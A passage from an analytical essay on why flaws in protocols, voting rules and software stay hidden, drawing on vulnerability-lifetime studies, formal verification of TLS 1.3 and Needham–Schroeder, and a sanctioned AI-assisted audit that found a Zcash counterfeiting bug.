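An explanation can predict how long a flaw stays hidden only if someone could have applied it on the day of publication, without knowing the flaw. Two of the six explanations have some value by that test: whether anyone would notice a failure, and how many capable people have a reason to look for one. Critics can only partly check for rare triggers and unstated properties at publication. Complexity is easy to measure early but predicts poorly, and a changed assumption describes the delay only in hindsight.

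A critic can judge in advance how visible a flaw's effects will be by imagining that the rules have just failed and asking who would know. Nobody could tell when the German electoral law failed, and negative voting weight lasted 38 years. An Indian candidate who lost a post to someone with lower marks could see what had happened, and went to court. The uniform-price auction is an exception. A seller can't see that a dealer is holding back demand, yet Vickrey described the problem within a year. He found it by reasoning about the rule, a method that works equally well whether or not failures are visible. But when failures are invisible, using the rule will not expose them, so discovery depends entirely on someone like Vickrey studying it.

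The number of capable people looking for a flaw seems to matter. Researchers broke almost a third of the 69 submissions to NIST's 2017 contest within 13 months, while the false-name flaw lasted 26 years, during most of which hardly anyone was auctioning combinations of items. But Rainbow lasted 17 years and was a finalist in a contest that invited attacks on its entries. At least two capable groups examined the Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol before Lowe did, but both focused on old keys, and the problem was a dishonest user. This explanation is also easy to abuse, because once a flaw has lasted for decades, anyone can say that nobody really looked. A fair test needs a count from before the discovery, such as published analyses or hours of expert work, and the histories of these flaws rarely include one.

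Complexity is a worse predictor. The flaw in the Wi-Fi standard, which ran to more than three thousand pages, stayed hidden for 13 years, while the flaw in instant-runoff voting, whose rules fit in a paragraph, stayed hidden for a century. The core of the Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol is also short, at three messages. The number of things a critic has to consider together may be a better measure. Lowe's attack on Needham–Schroeder involves two runs of the protocol, the OCB2 attack involves a long message and a shorter forged one, and the Wi-Fi attack involves the handshake and the encryption. An exception is the attack on the recursive protocol, which combines two certificates but took less than a year to find.

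Rare triggers help explain why non-monotonicity stayed hidden for so long. They explain the German case less well, because the old law failed in all 2,000 of the Interior Ministry's simulated elections, although surplus seats had been scarcer before 1990. Nobody can measure how rare an unknown failure is, but random trials can put an upper limit on its rate. If a rule failed in 0.3% of elections, the chance of seeing no failure in 1,000 random elections would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 1,000 trials without a failure make any higher rate unlikely. The limit applies only to the property tested and to elections like the simulated ones. It means very little for a protocol, because an attacker will deliberately choose the rare input that causes the failure.

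The German law also fits the idea that flaws last when nobody has stated the property they violate, because no text said that a party must not lose seats by gaining votes. OCB2 does not fit it, because everyone knew that OCB2 was supposed to make receivers reject forged messages, and the forgeries still took 14 years to appear. A critic can immediately see that a proposal has no list of properties, but it is much harder to see which property is missing from a list.

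Changed assumptions explain the bank cards and the false-name bids well, but only in hindsight. Nobody in 1973 could have known when bidders would be able to get a second identity for free. Flaws can also stay hidden for a long time when circumstances haven't changed. The theorem that researchers used to break SIKE was already fourteen years old when the underlying design appeared.

### Thousands of dated flaws in software

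Software offers far more cases. Programmers save each change to a shared program as a dated record called a commit, so a researcher who knows which commit fixed a flaw can often find the one that introduced it.

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, studied vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first. They merged reports from the project's security page and four public databases, then checked old versions of the code by hand to find when each flaw first appeared. They counted 140 vulnerabilities over 7.5 years and 15 releases. Of these, 87 were already in the code when the study period began in May 1998, and half of those went unreported for at least another 2.6 years. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

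That fall contradicted Rescorla's earlier paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, which could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox. They found that both became more secure with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code. However, Ozment and Schechter warn that vulnerability reports do not record how many people were searching, for how long or with what skill, so a fall in reports may mean fewer flaws or fewer searchers.

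Alexopoulos and colleagues automated the dating and checked their method against 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins people had already traced. A single estimate could easily be more than two years out, but the average error was about four months. Two newer studies cover the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) followed vulnerabilities through six versions that developers still maintained. *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, 2026) collected bugs of every kind.

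| Study | Code | Flaws | Time from introduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ozment and Schechter | OpenBSD | 87 present at the start | Median at least 2.6 years, counted from May 1998 |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 11 open-source projects | 5,436 vulnerabilities | Mean 4.1 years, median 3.0 |
| Przymus and colleagues | Linux kernel | 6,464 vulnerabilities | Median 5.4 years |
| Qu | Linux kernel | 125,183 bugs | Mean 2.1 years, median 0.7 |

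The two kernel figures differ largely because they measure different things. Przymus and colleagues count a vulnerability once for each release it affected and measure the time until developers fixed it in that release, which includes time after its discovery. Qu includes ordinary bugs, many of which are noticed quickly. Only 158 of the bugs in Qu's data have a number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

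Qu also reports that the share of bugs found within a year rose from 0% for those introduced in 2010 to 69% for those introduced in 2022. Some of that rise is probably an artefact of the data, which include only fixes that carry a particular tag. If few developers used the tag in 2010, quick fixes from that time would be missing.

Code age has the clearest connection with how long flaws last. In OpenBSD, 62% of the reported flaws dated from before the study, but so did 61% of the code in the final version, so the old code was no worse than the new. Alexopoulos and colleagues found average lifetimes ranging from two years in the Chromium browser to almost nine in Tcpdump, a tool for recording network traffic. In the four projects they examined most closely, lifetimes rose and fell with the average age of the code. Part of this connection is arithmetic, because a flaw cannot be older than the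 code or design that contains it.

The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential curve, as they would if every flaw had the same chance of discovery each month, however long it had been there. With a mean of 1,501 days, that chance is about 2% a month. In NIST's contest, by contrast, the rate of breaks fell by more than four fifths after the first 13 months. The two results are compatible because the contest rate covers proposals, some of which may have no flaw to find, while the software figure covers only flaws that somebody found.

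Some of the software evidence supports visibility as a predictor. Qu (2026) reports in *Who Writes the Bugs?* that race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two operations happens first, last 5.0 years on average. Deadlocks, in which two operations wait for each other forever, last 2.4 years. Both depend on timing, but a deadlock freezes the system, while a race condition may quietly corrupt data. However, Alexopoulos and colleagues found no reliable difference in lifetime between broad types of vulnerability within Linux, Chromium or Firefox. They saw differences across all 11 projects because some types are more common in projects where every type lasts longer. Race conditions may likewise last longer because they are concentrated in neglected parts of the kernel.

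Research on complexity mostly concerns whether reviewers catch a flaw at the start. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 Chromium OS reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. Reviewers were more likely to miss a defect when a change touched more directories, and when they had to understand code well beyond the few lines under review. This pattern fits the Wi-Fi flaw and Lowe's attack better than page count does. In the kernel, Przymus and colleagues found that the median commit that introduced a vulnerability added 56 lines, and the median fix added four. They did not compare these commits with harmless ones, so it is unclear whether large changes carry more risk per line.

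More serious kernel vulnerabilities were not repaired sooner. The median time from introduction to repair was 5.8 years for those rated critical and 4.3 years for those rated low, though both groups were small.

Evidence that more reviewers help is mixed. *A Security Perspective on Code Review* (2016) reports early evidence from Chromium that reviews by more than two people find more security issues. But *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) finds that vulnerabilities do not necessarily have shorter lives in projects with more contributors. Paul and colleagues were surprised to find that people who had done more reviews missed more, perhaps because projects give experienced reviewers the hardest code. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025), by Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, found that projects with more than 1,000 authors took a median of 68 days to repair a flaw after it was made public, against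 24 to 28 days in smaller projects.

Who looks for a flaw may matter more than how many people look. Kernel bugs lasted 0.88 years on average when their own authors fixed them and 2.59 years when somebody else did, according to Qu. The gap is exaggerated because authors who have stopped working on the kernel can't fix their old bugs. Bugs in the drivers for CAN, a network used inside cars, lasted 4.2 years, compared with about 1.4 years in Intel's graphics code, which has active maintainers and its own automated testing. Qu also identifies 117 "super-reviewers" who catch bugs 47% faster than average, but this is weak evidence because being at least 20% faster than average was one of the criteria for inclusion in the group.

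In code, as in designs, flaws often arise where separate parts meet, and the repair can be tiny, like the single name that Lowe added to message 2. But a large program contains hundreds of flaws and many people run it every day, so crashes and automated tests keep exposing some of them. A flawed design can run for decades without a visible failure, because every machine and official is following the rules. A software flaw also often lacks a single starting date. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* finds that a vulnerability takes at least four commits on average to come about, whereas a protocol or voting law is usually introduced complete, on one day. The software studies are therefore a better guide to what delays discovery than to how many years a design flaw will stay hidden.

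### Whether a security proof predicts safety

A reader can also check on the day of publication whether a scheme has a security proof. In cryptography this is usually a reduction, which shows that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. If the problem turns out to be easy, as it did for SIKE, the reduction is still correct but no longer gives any reason to think the scheme is secure.

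In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004), Koblitz and Menezes argued that the theorem-proof style of mathematics has limited relevance to the security of public-key systems and often leads to confusing and misleading papers. Koblitz is one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, so the criticism came from inside the field. They did not reject every result, and thought the formal argument agreed with common sense in some cases. The version published under the same title in 2007 is slightly milder and describes the style as "often" of limited relevance.

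A reduction that loses efficiency can be hard to interpret. Suppose the proof turns any attack on a scheme into a solution to the hard problem, but the solution takes 2⁴⁰ times as long as the attack. If the problem needs 2¹²⁸ steps, the proof rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2⁸⁸ steps. A reader who remembers that the scheme is "as hard as" a 128-bit problem will think it about a trillion times stronger than anyone has proved.

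Koblitz and Menezes also object to what proofs leave out. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, their overview of fifteen years of such papers, has chapters on protocols with deficient descriptions and on inadequate definitions of security. Its journal version includes a table of major security claims whose proofs contained fallacies. The first entry is OAEP, a way of padding messages before public-key encryption, which Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published in 1994. Victor Shoup later showed that their proof did not cover everything it claimed to. But in 2001 other cryptographers proved by a different argument that OAEP is secure with RSA, the cipher people normally used it with. For those users the fallacy did not hide a serious flaw, whereas the mistake in the proof of OCB2 concealed a complete break. The table therefore does not show how often proved schemes fail.

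The theoretical cryptographer Oded Goldreich replied in a 2006 essay, *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, that the critique rested on philosophical mistakes and misunderstood what theoretical research had achieved. The cryptographer Ivan Damgård was more conciliatory, arguing in 2007 that theorists and practitioners both tend to overlook what a security proof means in practice. Both replies concern what proofs are for. Defenders and critics of proofs can accept every entry in the table of fallacies and still disagree about whether cryptographers should check their proofs more carefully or readers should trust proofs less.

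Neither side has calculated failure rates, and a list of failures alone can mislead. Suppose attackers break 20 of 200 schemes that have proofs and 15 of 50 that don't. The failure rate would be 10% with a proof and 30% without, even though most of the broken schemes had proofs.

Even that comparison would not show that proofs make schemes safer, because careful designers may be more likely to write them. A fair comparison group is also hard to find. Rescorla, in comments reproduced in *On Provable Security*, describes reduction proofs as all but compulsory for new schemes, so schemes without them are likely to be unusual in other ways. Researchers would have to agree on what counts as a failure too, which could be a gap in the argument, a supposedly hard problem that turns out to be easy, or an attack outside the model.

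A reasonable first step would be to sort the 69 schemes in NIST's 2017 contest by whether a complete proof covered the version submitted, then compare the shares that attackers broke. The result would still be rough. If the two groups were equal in size, a gap of less than about 24 percentage points could easily be due to chance, and that threshold would be higher still because many of the breaks came from the same few discoveries.

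## What formal verification found early, and what it missed

Several designs have dated records of what happened when they were checked by computer. Formal verification uses two main kinds of program. A model checker searches the possible runs of a modelled system for one that violates a property. A theorem prover checks a general argument line by line, and a person usually has to supply the difficult steps.

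### How a model checker searches a protocol

Lowe applied a model checker called FDR to the Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol. His model includes an intruder as well as Alice, who can start one run, and Bob, who can answer one. It leaves out the four messages that fetch public keys and uses no real encryption. An encrypted message is a record of a key's name and some contents, and only the holder of the matching key can read the contents.

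Lowe told the program what the intruder could do, not which attacks to try. The intruder could overhear or intercept any message, decrypt messages encrypted with his own key, build new messages from numbers he knew, and replay any message, even one he could not decrypt. As in the Dolev–Yao model, he was also an ordinary user, so Alice might choose to talk to him.

The property to check is that Bob finishes a run with Alice only if Alice has started a run with Bob. The search then goes as follows:

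1. FDR starts from the state in which nobody has sent anything and the intruder knows one number of his own.
2. It lists every event that could happen next. At first, Alice can ask to talk to Bob or to the intruder.
3. It follows each event to a new state, which records how far Alice and Bob have got and what the intruder now knows.
4. If the events so far violate the property, it stops and prints them.
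5. Otherwise it repeats the process from each new state until there are no new ones left.

For the original protocol, FDR printed a list of eight events. In the first two, Alice asks to talk to the intruder and begins a run with him. The other six alternate between interceptions and forgeries, with one pair for each of the protocol's three messages. The eight events make up the attack Lowe had described in 1995, and anyone can check the list by hand without trusting the program.

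FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol, in which Bob's reply includes his name. But it had searched only a system in which Alice and Bob each take part in one run. An attacker on a real network might combine what he learns from thousands of runs.

Lowe closed this gap with a proof by hand. Suppose an intruder on a large network poses as Alice and gets Bob to finish a run. The intruder must have returned Bob's number, Nb, which Bob sent in a message that only Alice can open. To learn the number, the intruder had to pass that message to Alice and get her to reveal it. She accepts such a message only in a run she has started, and only if it names the person she thinks she is talking to. This message names Bob, so Alice must have started a run with Bob, and Bob is not deceived. For the other direction, where the intruder poses as Bob, Lowe showed that any attack would need just one run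 each from Alice and Bob, so FDR would have found it. Several intruders are no stronger than one, because an attack still works if they all share one name, one key and one number.

The proof assumes that nobody mistakes one kind of message for another, and that the intruder cannot split an encrypted message into smaller encrypted messages. Lowe warned that a common way of encrypting long messages can make the second assumption false.

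### A second tool on the same protocol

Catherine Meadows, of the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL), dropped the first assumption in *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol*. She used the NRL Protocol Analyzer, which works backwards. The user describes a state in which an attack has succeeded, and the program works out every state that could have come just before it, and so on back to the start.

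| | FDR | NRL Protocol Analyzer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of search | Forwards from the start | Backwards from a successful attack |
| Runs considered | One each for Alice and Bob | Any number |
| What keeps the search finite | Lowe's proof by hand | Lemmas that the user chooses by trial and error and the tool proves |
| States examined for the repaired protocol | 251 in each direction | 57 and 128 |
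| Time on the same type of machine | Shorter | About four times as long |

Meadows reproduced Lowe's attack and found others. In one, Charlie poses as Alice and sends Bob a first message. Bob replies with Charlie's number and Nb, encrypted with Alice's key. Charlie forwards this reply to Alice as if it were the first message of a new run, which should contain a number and a name. Alice mistakes Nb for a user's name and asks the server for that user's public key. Her request is unencrypted, so Charlie can read Nb. FDR could not have found this attack, because Lowe's model did not allow a number to be mistaken for a name and had no server.

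Another attack, which Meadows called "rather quaint", works when Alice runs the protocol with herself. Charlie sends Alice's first message back to her, and she accepts it as the reply.

Lowe's repair blocked all of these attacks, even when names and numbers could still be confused, because the three messages now contained different numbers of items. Meadows therefore independently supported Lowe's hand proof. On the original protocol, however, one of the searches never finished because the number of states grew until the Analyzer used up the computer's resources.

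### Old designs under the same tests

ISO/IEC 9798 is an international standard for authentication, and other standards, including banking guidelines, require its use. It had gone through several revisions to correct weaknesses, most recently in 2010. In *Provably Repairing the ISO/IEC 9798 Standard for Entity Authentication* (2012), Basin, Cremers and Meier used a tool called Scyther to check the standard's 17 protocols at the request of a Japanese government committee. They found attacks on five protocols and two variants.

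One of the protocols has only two messages. Alice sends Bob a timestamp and a check value, which she computes from the timestamp, Bob's name and a key the two share. Bob replies with his own timestamp and a check value computed from it and Alice's name. Both messages have the same form, so Bob's reply looks like the opening of a new session. An attacker can deliver it to Alice as one, and she will believe that Bob is trying to start a session with her. If Alice has a session with herself, the attacker only needs to send her message back to her, as in Meadows's example.

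In two other protocols, a trusted server hands out keys, and the standard did not forbid the server from also acting as an ordinary participant. Bob could then conclude that Alice was present when she had not taken part.

The editions that Basin and colleagues checked dated from 1998, 1999 and 2008, so some of the flawed text had stood for up to 14 years. Some of the weaknesses were known for part of that time. An earlier study with FDR had reported similar attacks on some of the protocols, but the weaknesses remained in the standard. The trusted-server flaws were new, as the FDR study had reported "no attack" on the two protocols affected.

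The standard gave no threat model and did not define the properties its protocols were meant to have, so Basin and colleagues had to choose both before they could check anything. Their main repair puts a label in each check value to show which protocol and message it belongs to. Software wrote the proofs for the repaired protocols in under 20 seconds, and Isabelle, the program Paulson had used, checked them in under three hours. The ISO working group agreed to issue a corrected standard.

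Chord's designers made a stronger claim when they published it in 2001, listing "provable correctness" among its distinguishing features. Chord lets a changing group of computers store data without a central server. The computers form a ring ordered by identification number, and each keeps a pointer to the next computer and a spare pointer to the one after that. In *Lightweight Modeling in Promela/Spin and Alloy*, a lecture at Princeton, Zave (2010) showed that the full protocol was incorrect and that the only proof left out computer failures. The latency was nine years. In 2011, the original Chord article won an award for lasting influence.

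Zave's *Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord* later gave a set of failing cases. The simplest starts with two computers, numbered 25 and 60.

| Stage | Pointers held by 25 | Pointers held by 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two computers in the ring | 60, spare 25 | 25, spare 60 |
| 19 and 31 join | 31, spare 25 | 19, spare 60 |
| 19 and 31 fail | 25 | 60 |

When the new computers join, the old ones, 25 and 60, update their main pointers first and their spares later. If the new computers fail in between, 25 and 60 each fall back on a spare that points to the computer holding it. The ring has then split into two rings of one computer each, and the protocol can never rejoin them.

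Zave's model of Chord took about 100 lines in the Alloy language. Alloy's analyser tries every case for networks of five to eight computers, but only for sequences of fewer than five events, and a typical failing case needed about 20. Zave had to work out the long sequences by hand, backwards from a broken ring, and then confirm them with the analyser, so the tool was only partly responsible for finding the flaws. Writing the properties precisely enough for a machine to check also helped, because the published versions were partly ambiguous.

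The practical harm is uncertain. David Wetherall, who reviewed the article for the journal, pointed out that working systems have to survive worse failures than those in the model and may have their own ways to repair a broken ring. Zave eventually produced a correct and efficient version, reported in *How to Make Chord Correct*.

### Searching every small election

Searching all small cases also works well for voting rules. With 17 voters, a candidate who would have won an instant-runoff election can lose by gaining votes. Suppose six voters rank the candidates A, B, C, six rank them B, C, A, and five rank them C, A, B. C is eliminated first, and A beats B 11 to 6. If two of B's supporters switch to A, B, C, then B is eliminated first, and C beats A 9 to 8.

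If every voter ranks all three candidates, 17 voters can produce only 26,334 different sets of ballots. A program could try all of them, with every possible switch towards the winner, in seconds. The German Interior Ministry's simulations sampled elections at random, so they could have missed a rare failure that an exhaustive search of the same elections would find. The results of an exhaustive search wouldn't extend to larger elections, though, unless somebody proved a result like Lowe's.

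The Conference on Automated Deduction (CADE), whose members build theorem provers, elected its trustees by a rule it called the single transferable vote. In *Analysing Vote Counting Algorithms Via Logic*, Beckert, Goré and Schürmann (2013) expressed in formal logic what such a rule should achieve, then used a program to generate elections in which CADE's rule did not meet that standard.

CADE filled one seat at a time by majority, then removed the winner from all the ballots and started again. Suppose 60 voters rank A, B, C and 40 rank D, E, F, with three seats to fill. Under the ordinary single transferable vote, a candidate needs 26 votes, so A and D are both elected, A's spare votes elect B, and the smaller group gets one seat. Under CADE's rule, the 60 voters elect A, then B, then C. Beckert and colleagues concluded that "single transferable vote" was the wrong name. The rule may suit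 a body that wants every trustee to have majority support, but the name would lead people to expect minorities to win seats.

### TLS 1.3 before its release

Most criticism of earlier versions of TLS, and of its predecessor SSL, came after release. In *TLS*, Paterson describes the first version of SSL as "broken at birth" and the second as flawed in several ways. After TLS 1.2 appeared in 2008, researchers published a series of increasingly practical attacks on it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, usually issued a patch or fixed the problem in the next version.

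The IETF began work on TLS 1.3 in the spring of 2014 and changed its approach. It asked academics to analyse the public drafts, as Blanchet (2017), in *TLS 1.3 Verification*, recounts. Cremers, Horvat and colleagues, in *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, modelled draft 10 with a prover called Tamarin, which can consider any number of simultaneous connections. They proved that the draft met its main goals. Then they added a proposed feature that let a server ask a client for proof of identity late in a connection, and found an attack:

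1. Alice connects to Charlie, and Charlie connects to Bob's server. Each connection leaves behind a shared key for resuming it later.
2. Alice resumes her connection with Charlie. Charlie resumes his with Bob and copies the random numbers from each connection into the other, so that the two exchanges match.
3. Bob asks Charlie to prove his identity. Charlie passes the request to Alice, who signs a digest of her exchange with him.
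4. The digest is the same for both connections, so Charlie forwards the signature and Bob accepts him as Alice.

Each exchange ends with "Finished" messages, which differ between the two connections because they depend on the secret keys. The signed digest left them out. Draft 11 made the signature cover the client's Finished message, which appears to stop the attack. Someone had already suggested this change, but the working group did not know that security depended on it.

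Cremers and colleagues reported the attack by 21 February 2016, two and a half years before the IETF published the final standard in August 2018. They compare it to the Triple Handshake attack on earlier versions of TLS, which other researchers published in 2014, when TLS 1.2 was six years old.

Signal, the messaging service, had a similar experience with PQXDH, a method for two users to agree on a first key that should stay secret even from a future quantum computer. Signal was already using PQXDH when it published the design in September 2023. Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues analysed it with two provers and released their first findings about a month later (*Formal verification of the PQXDH Post-Quantum key agreement protocol*, 2024). The specification did not rule out encodings that would let an attacker pass off one type of public key as another. It also relied on the quantum-resistant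 component having a property that the stated requirements did not guarantee. Signal's own software had neither problem because of the encodings and component it used. Signal corrected the specification, and one of its employees co-authored the analysis.

| Design and flaw | Published | Flaw made public | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 9798, trusted server in two roles | 2008 or earlier | 2012 | At least 4 years |
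| Chord, ring that cannot repair itself | 2001 | 2010 | 9 years |
| TLS 1.2, Triple Handshake | 2008 | 2014 | 6 years |
| TLS 1.3, late client authentication | Proposed during drafting | By February 2016 | Before release |
| PQXDH, gaps in the document | September 2023 | October 2023 | About a month |

### Tools or the open process

The tools alone don't fully explain these shorter delays, because they had existed for years before anyone used them this way. Lowe published his FDR analysis in 1996, twelve years before TLS 1.2. The Wi-Fi handshake had a formal proof by 2005, but its key-reinstallation flaw lasted until 2017. A tool had already exposed weaknesses in ISO/IEC 9798, but the standards body then failed to remove them. The IETF's invitation changed when the analysis happened and ensured that somebody would act on it. The many early breaks in NIST's contests also suggest that openness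 helps expose flaws early, even without protocol provers.

There was also more interest in TLS by then. *A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3*, by Cremers, Horvat and colleagues, describes a flood of attacks after 2011. If the IETF had drafted a version just as openly in 2005, it would probably have attracted fewer critics.

But an open process might not have exposed the late-authentication attack without a tool. The attack combines a first connection, a resumed one and a late request for a signature, with Charlie in the middle of all three. Many of the pen-and-paper proofs for TLS 1.3 treated each mode of connection separately. The Tamarin analysis covered them together, though people had to guide the tool through much of the proof. Most plausibly, the open process brought the analysis forward by years, and Tamarin made this flaw much easier to find. We can't tell from one protocol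 how much each contributed.

The IETF has since made formal analysis a regular part of changing TLS. In 2024 the TLS working group's chairs set up a Formal Analysis Triage Team, a panel of volunteers experienced in formal analysis. When the group takes up a proposed change, the chairs ask the panel whether the change could undermine earlier proofs and, if so, what kind of new analysis it needs. The panel only advises the working group, which decides what to do. Someone still has to volunteer to do any new proof, which can take months.

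The group had good reason to formalise this, because a proof about one version may not hold for the next. TLS 1.3 changed so much between drafts 10 and 21 that Cremers and colleagues had to build a substantially different model, which took about three months. Loading the model alone required more than 10 gigabytes of memory, and one automatic proof was almost a million lines long.

### Errors in the model and in the list of properties

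Once a machine has checked every step of an argument, the remaining errors are mostly in the model of the rules and the list of properties that people gave it. TLS 1.3 has a known example of each.

The first is an attack called Selfie. Two computers can use TLS 1.3 with a secret key they agreed on beforehand instead of the certificates that normally show who they are. In *Selfie*, Drucker and Gueron considered a network in which each computer acts as both client and server. Alice opens a connection to Bob with their shared key. An attacker sends her opening message back to her own server, which also has the key and answers correctly. Alice believes she has reached Bob, but she is connected to her own server. If she asks Bob to keep a backup, her own machine could confirm that it has one.

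Drucker and Gueron published the attack in the spring of 2019, about eight months after the final standard. It violates the property that each side knows whom it is talking to. The IETF had listed this property, and researchers had proved it, but their proofs relied on an assumption about who would use the key and in what role. That assumption fails when one computer uses the key in both roles.

Kobeissi (2019), in *selfie attack*, wrote that the proofs' failure to find Selfie was not particularly surprising, because they dealt mainly with attacks that have much more damaging consequences. He had worked on one of the verification projects, so he had an interest in defending them, but his point is reasonable. Selfie requires an unusual setup, and most web browsing doesn't use keys agreed in advance.

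Earlier work suggests that Selfie could have been anticipated. More than twenty years before, Meadows had found a protocol that failed when a party communicated with itself, and Basin and colleagues had found the same weakness in an international standard. In an exchange with Feng on the IETF's mailing list, John Mattsson of Ericsson cited lecture notes from 2009 that described what looked like the same attack. A footnote in the 2017 analysis by Cremers and colleagues mentions a party that is its own partner, but only as an exception to a claim about stolen signing keys. Housley (2020), in *Guidance for External PSK Usage in TLS*, described Selfie as a special case of a wider problem. If three or more computers share one key, an attacker can redirect a message meant for one of them to another.

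The second example violates no property on the list, because nobody had promised that clients would know whether a server had accepted their identity. A server may ask a client for a certificate, reject it silently and carry on with the connection. Cremers and colleagues imagine a server that keeps data from identified clients in a secure database and everything else in an insecure log. A client that wrongly believes the server has accepted its certificate may send sensitive data, which ends up in the log. The working group knew about this before the standard came out and decided to leave it to the applications that use TLS, but the analysis by Cremers and colleagues suggests that some programmers will assume clients do know.

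Researchers can extend a model once they know what it leaves out. Most protocol provers used to treat encryption as perfect, which is why Paulson's proof missed the reused pad. *Automated Analysis of Protocols that use Authenticated Encryption* (Cremers, Dax and colleagues, 2023) gave Tamarin more realistic models of encryption, including methods that let one encrypted message open as different texts under two different keys. A sender could use this to defeat Facebook's system for reporting abuse, because the same attachment could appear abusive to the recipient and innocent to Facebook. Tamarin then found this attack and several others automatically. People had already found these attacks by hand, and their work guided the improvements to the models. But with the new models, Tamarin also found unexpected behaviour in other protocols, including WhatsApp's group messaging.

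Errors can also arise where a verified part meets the rest of a system. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, tested three systems that had machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the proved parts to the network, the disk and other software, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered. These are software bugs, not design flaws. Verification seems to have worked well where developers applied it, but users of these "verified" systems would still have run into crashes and wrong answers.

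Critics benefit from seeing exactly what a model leaves out. Cremers and colleagues put the whole TLS 1.3 draft online, with notes beside the text showing how they modelled each part or that they had left it out. Beside the passage on signatures, for example, they explain that the model does not cover the choice between different signing methods. A reader who wants to attack the standard can start there without learning Tamarin. The notes help less with missing properties, because a guarantee that isn't in the standard has no passage to annotate.

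## Competitions, audits and AI reviewers

Formal verification checks a design against written properties and assumptions. Finding the missing ones takes a determined critic, and most readers of a new design have little reason to look that hard. A journal referee, for example, gets the same credit for approving a flawed paper as for catching the flaw.

Review becomes adversarial when the reviewer gains by breaking the design. It works better if the design stays fixed, because a revision can invalidate earlier critics' findings, and if attacks are public, because later critics can build on them. NIST's contests come close to this, although teams may revise their schemes during the contest. Liu's (2025) *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, written on NIST's behalf, encourages attacks on the remaining signature schemes and asks for reports of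 errors in their specifications and proofs.

### Who looks, and what they gain

Owners who can't run a contest usually hire an auditor or offer a bounty, a cash reward for anyone who reports a serious flaw.

| | Open competition | Paid audit | Bounty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who looks | Academics, rival designers and anyone else | People the owner hires | Anyone |
| For how long | Years | Usually weeks | As long as the offer stands |
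| What a flaw earns its finder | A publication, and perhaps a rival's elimination | Reputation, since the fee is usually the same either way | Cash |
| Who hears about a search that found nothing | Usually nobody | The owner, and the public if the report comes out | Usually nobody |

Bounties attract many people but may produce little deep work. Suppose a bounty hunter sees a 2% chance of finding a flaw in 200 hours, and the reward is $100,000. The expected pay is $2,000, or $10 an hour, so a sensible hunter looks for shallower flaws. An auditor on a fixed fee can spend the 200 hours but loses nothing by missing the flaw, at least until somebody else finds it. In a competition, reviewers focus on the schemes that might win, and flaws in a rejected scheme can go unnoticed for years.

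### A missing equation in Zcash

Orchard, Zcash's newer system for private payments, went live on 31 May 2022. Like the 2014 system, it relies on short cryptographic proofs that payers have followed the rules. Programmers turn the rules into a long list of equations, called a circuit, and the network accepts any payment whose hidden numbers satisfy all of them.

A missing equation should have forced two parts of a calculation to use the same value. Without it, an attacker could choose one of the values freely and spend the same coins repeatedly. Software that followed the protocol always filled in the right value, so ordinary payments did not reveal the flaw.

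Shielded Labs, an organisation that works on Zcash, hired the security engineer Taylor Hornby in April 2026 to look for flaws before criminals did. He found the flaw on 29 May, the day after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, while using that model in a narrowly targeted review of the Orchard circuit. With the model's help, he also wrote a working exploit that produced unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby write in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that the flaw had escaped "years of scrutiny by many of the world's best cryptographers".

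The repair was fast. According to OSV's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, Hornby told Zcash's engineers before midnight on 29 May. Three days later the network stopped accepting Orchard payments, and about a day after that it resumed them with a corrected circuit.

By the definitions used here, this was closer to a software bug than a design flaw, because the written rules included the condition but the circuit didn't enforce it. In practice, however, the circuit served as the rule. Both main Zcash programs, zcashd and Zebra, needed the fix, so having two programs gave no protection.

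The new model may not be the only reason for the discovery. Hornby had already been using AI tools for weeks, which suggests the new model mattered, but he had also narrowed the search to one circuit and built his own software and prompts to direct the model. Nobody has reported giving an older model the same circuit and instructions, which would help show how much the new model contributed.

Nobody can tell from the cryptography whether a thief exploited the flaw before it was found. A double payment looks identical to an honest one because the system is designed to hide the details that would distinguish them. Zcash counts the coins that enter and leave each pool, which shows that the total supply is intact but not whether some of the coins still inside the Orchard pool are counterfeit.

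Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone exploited the flaw before it was discovered, partly because so many experts had missed it. That is some evidence, but it comes from the people who commissioned and carried out the search, and a thief who had found the flaw would have kept quiet. Wilcox and colleagues are exploring an upgrade that would move everyone's coins into a new pool and count them as they left Orchard. If more coins tried to leave than had entered, the excess would be counterfeit. A reader commented below the post that a quick thief could move coins first, leaving honest owners with the shortfall.

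Shielded Labs has also started a project to formally verify the circuit. A proof that the circuit enforces every written rule would have exposed this flaw, though not a mistake in the rules themselves.

### HAWK and the symmetry nobody had used

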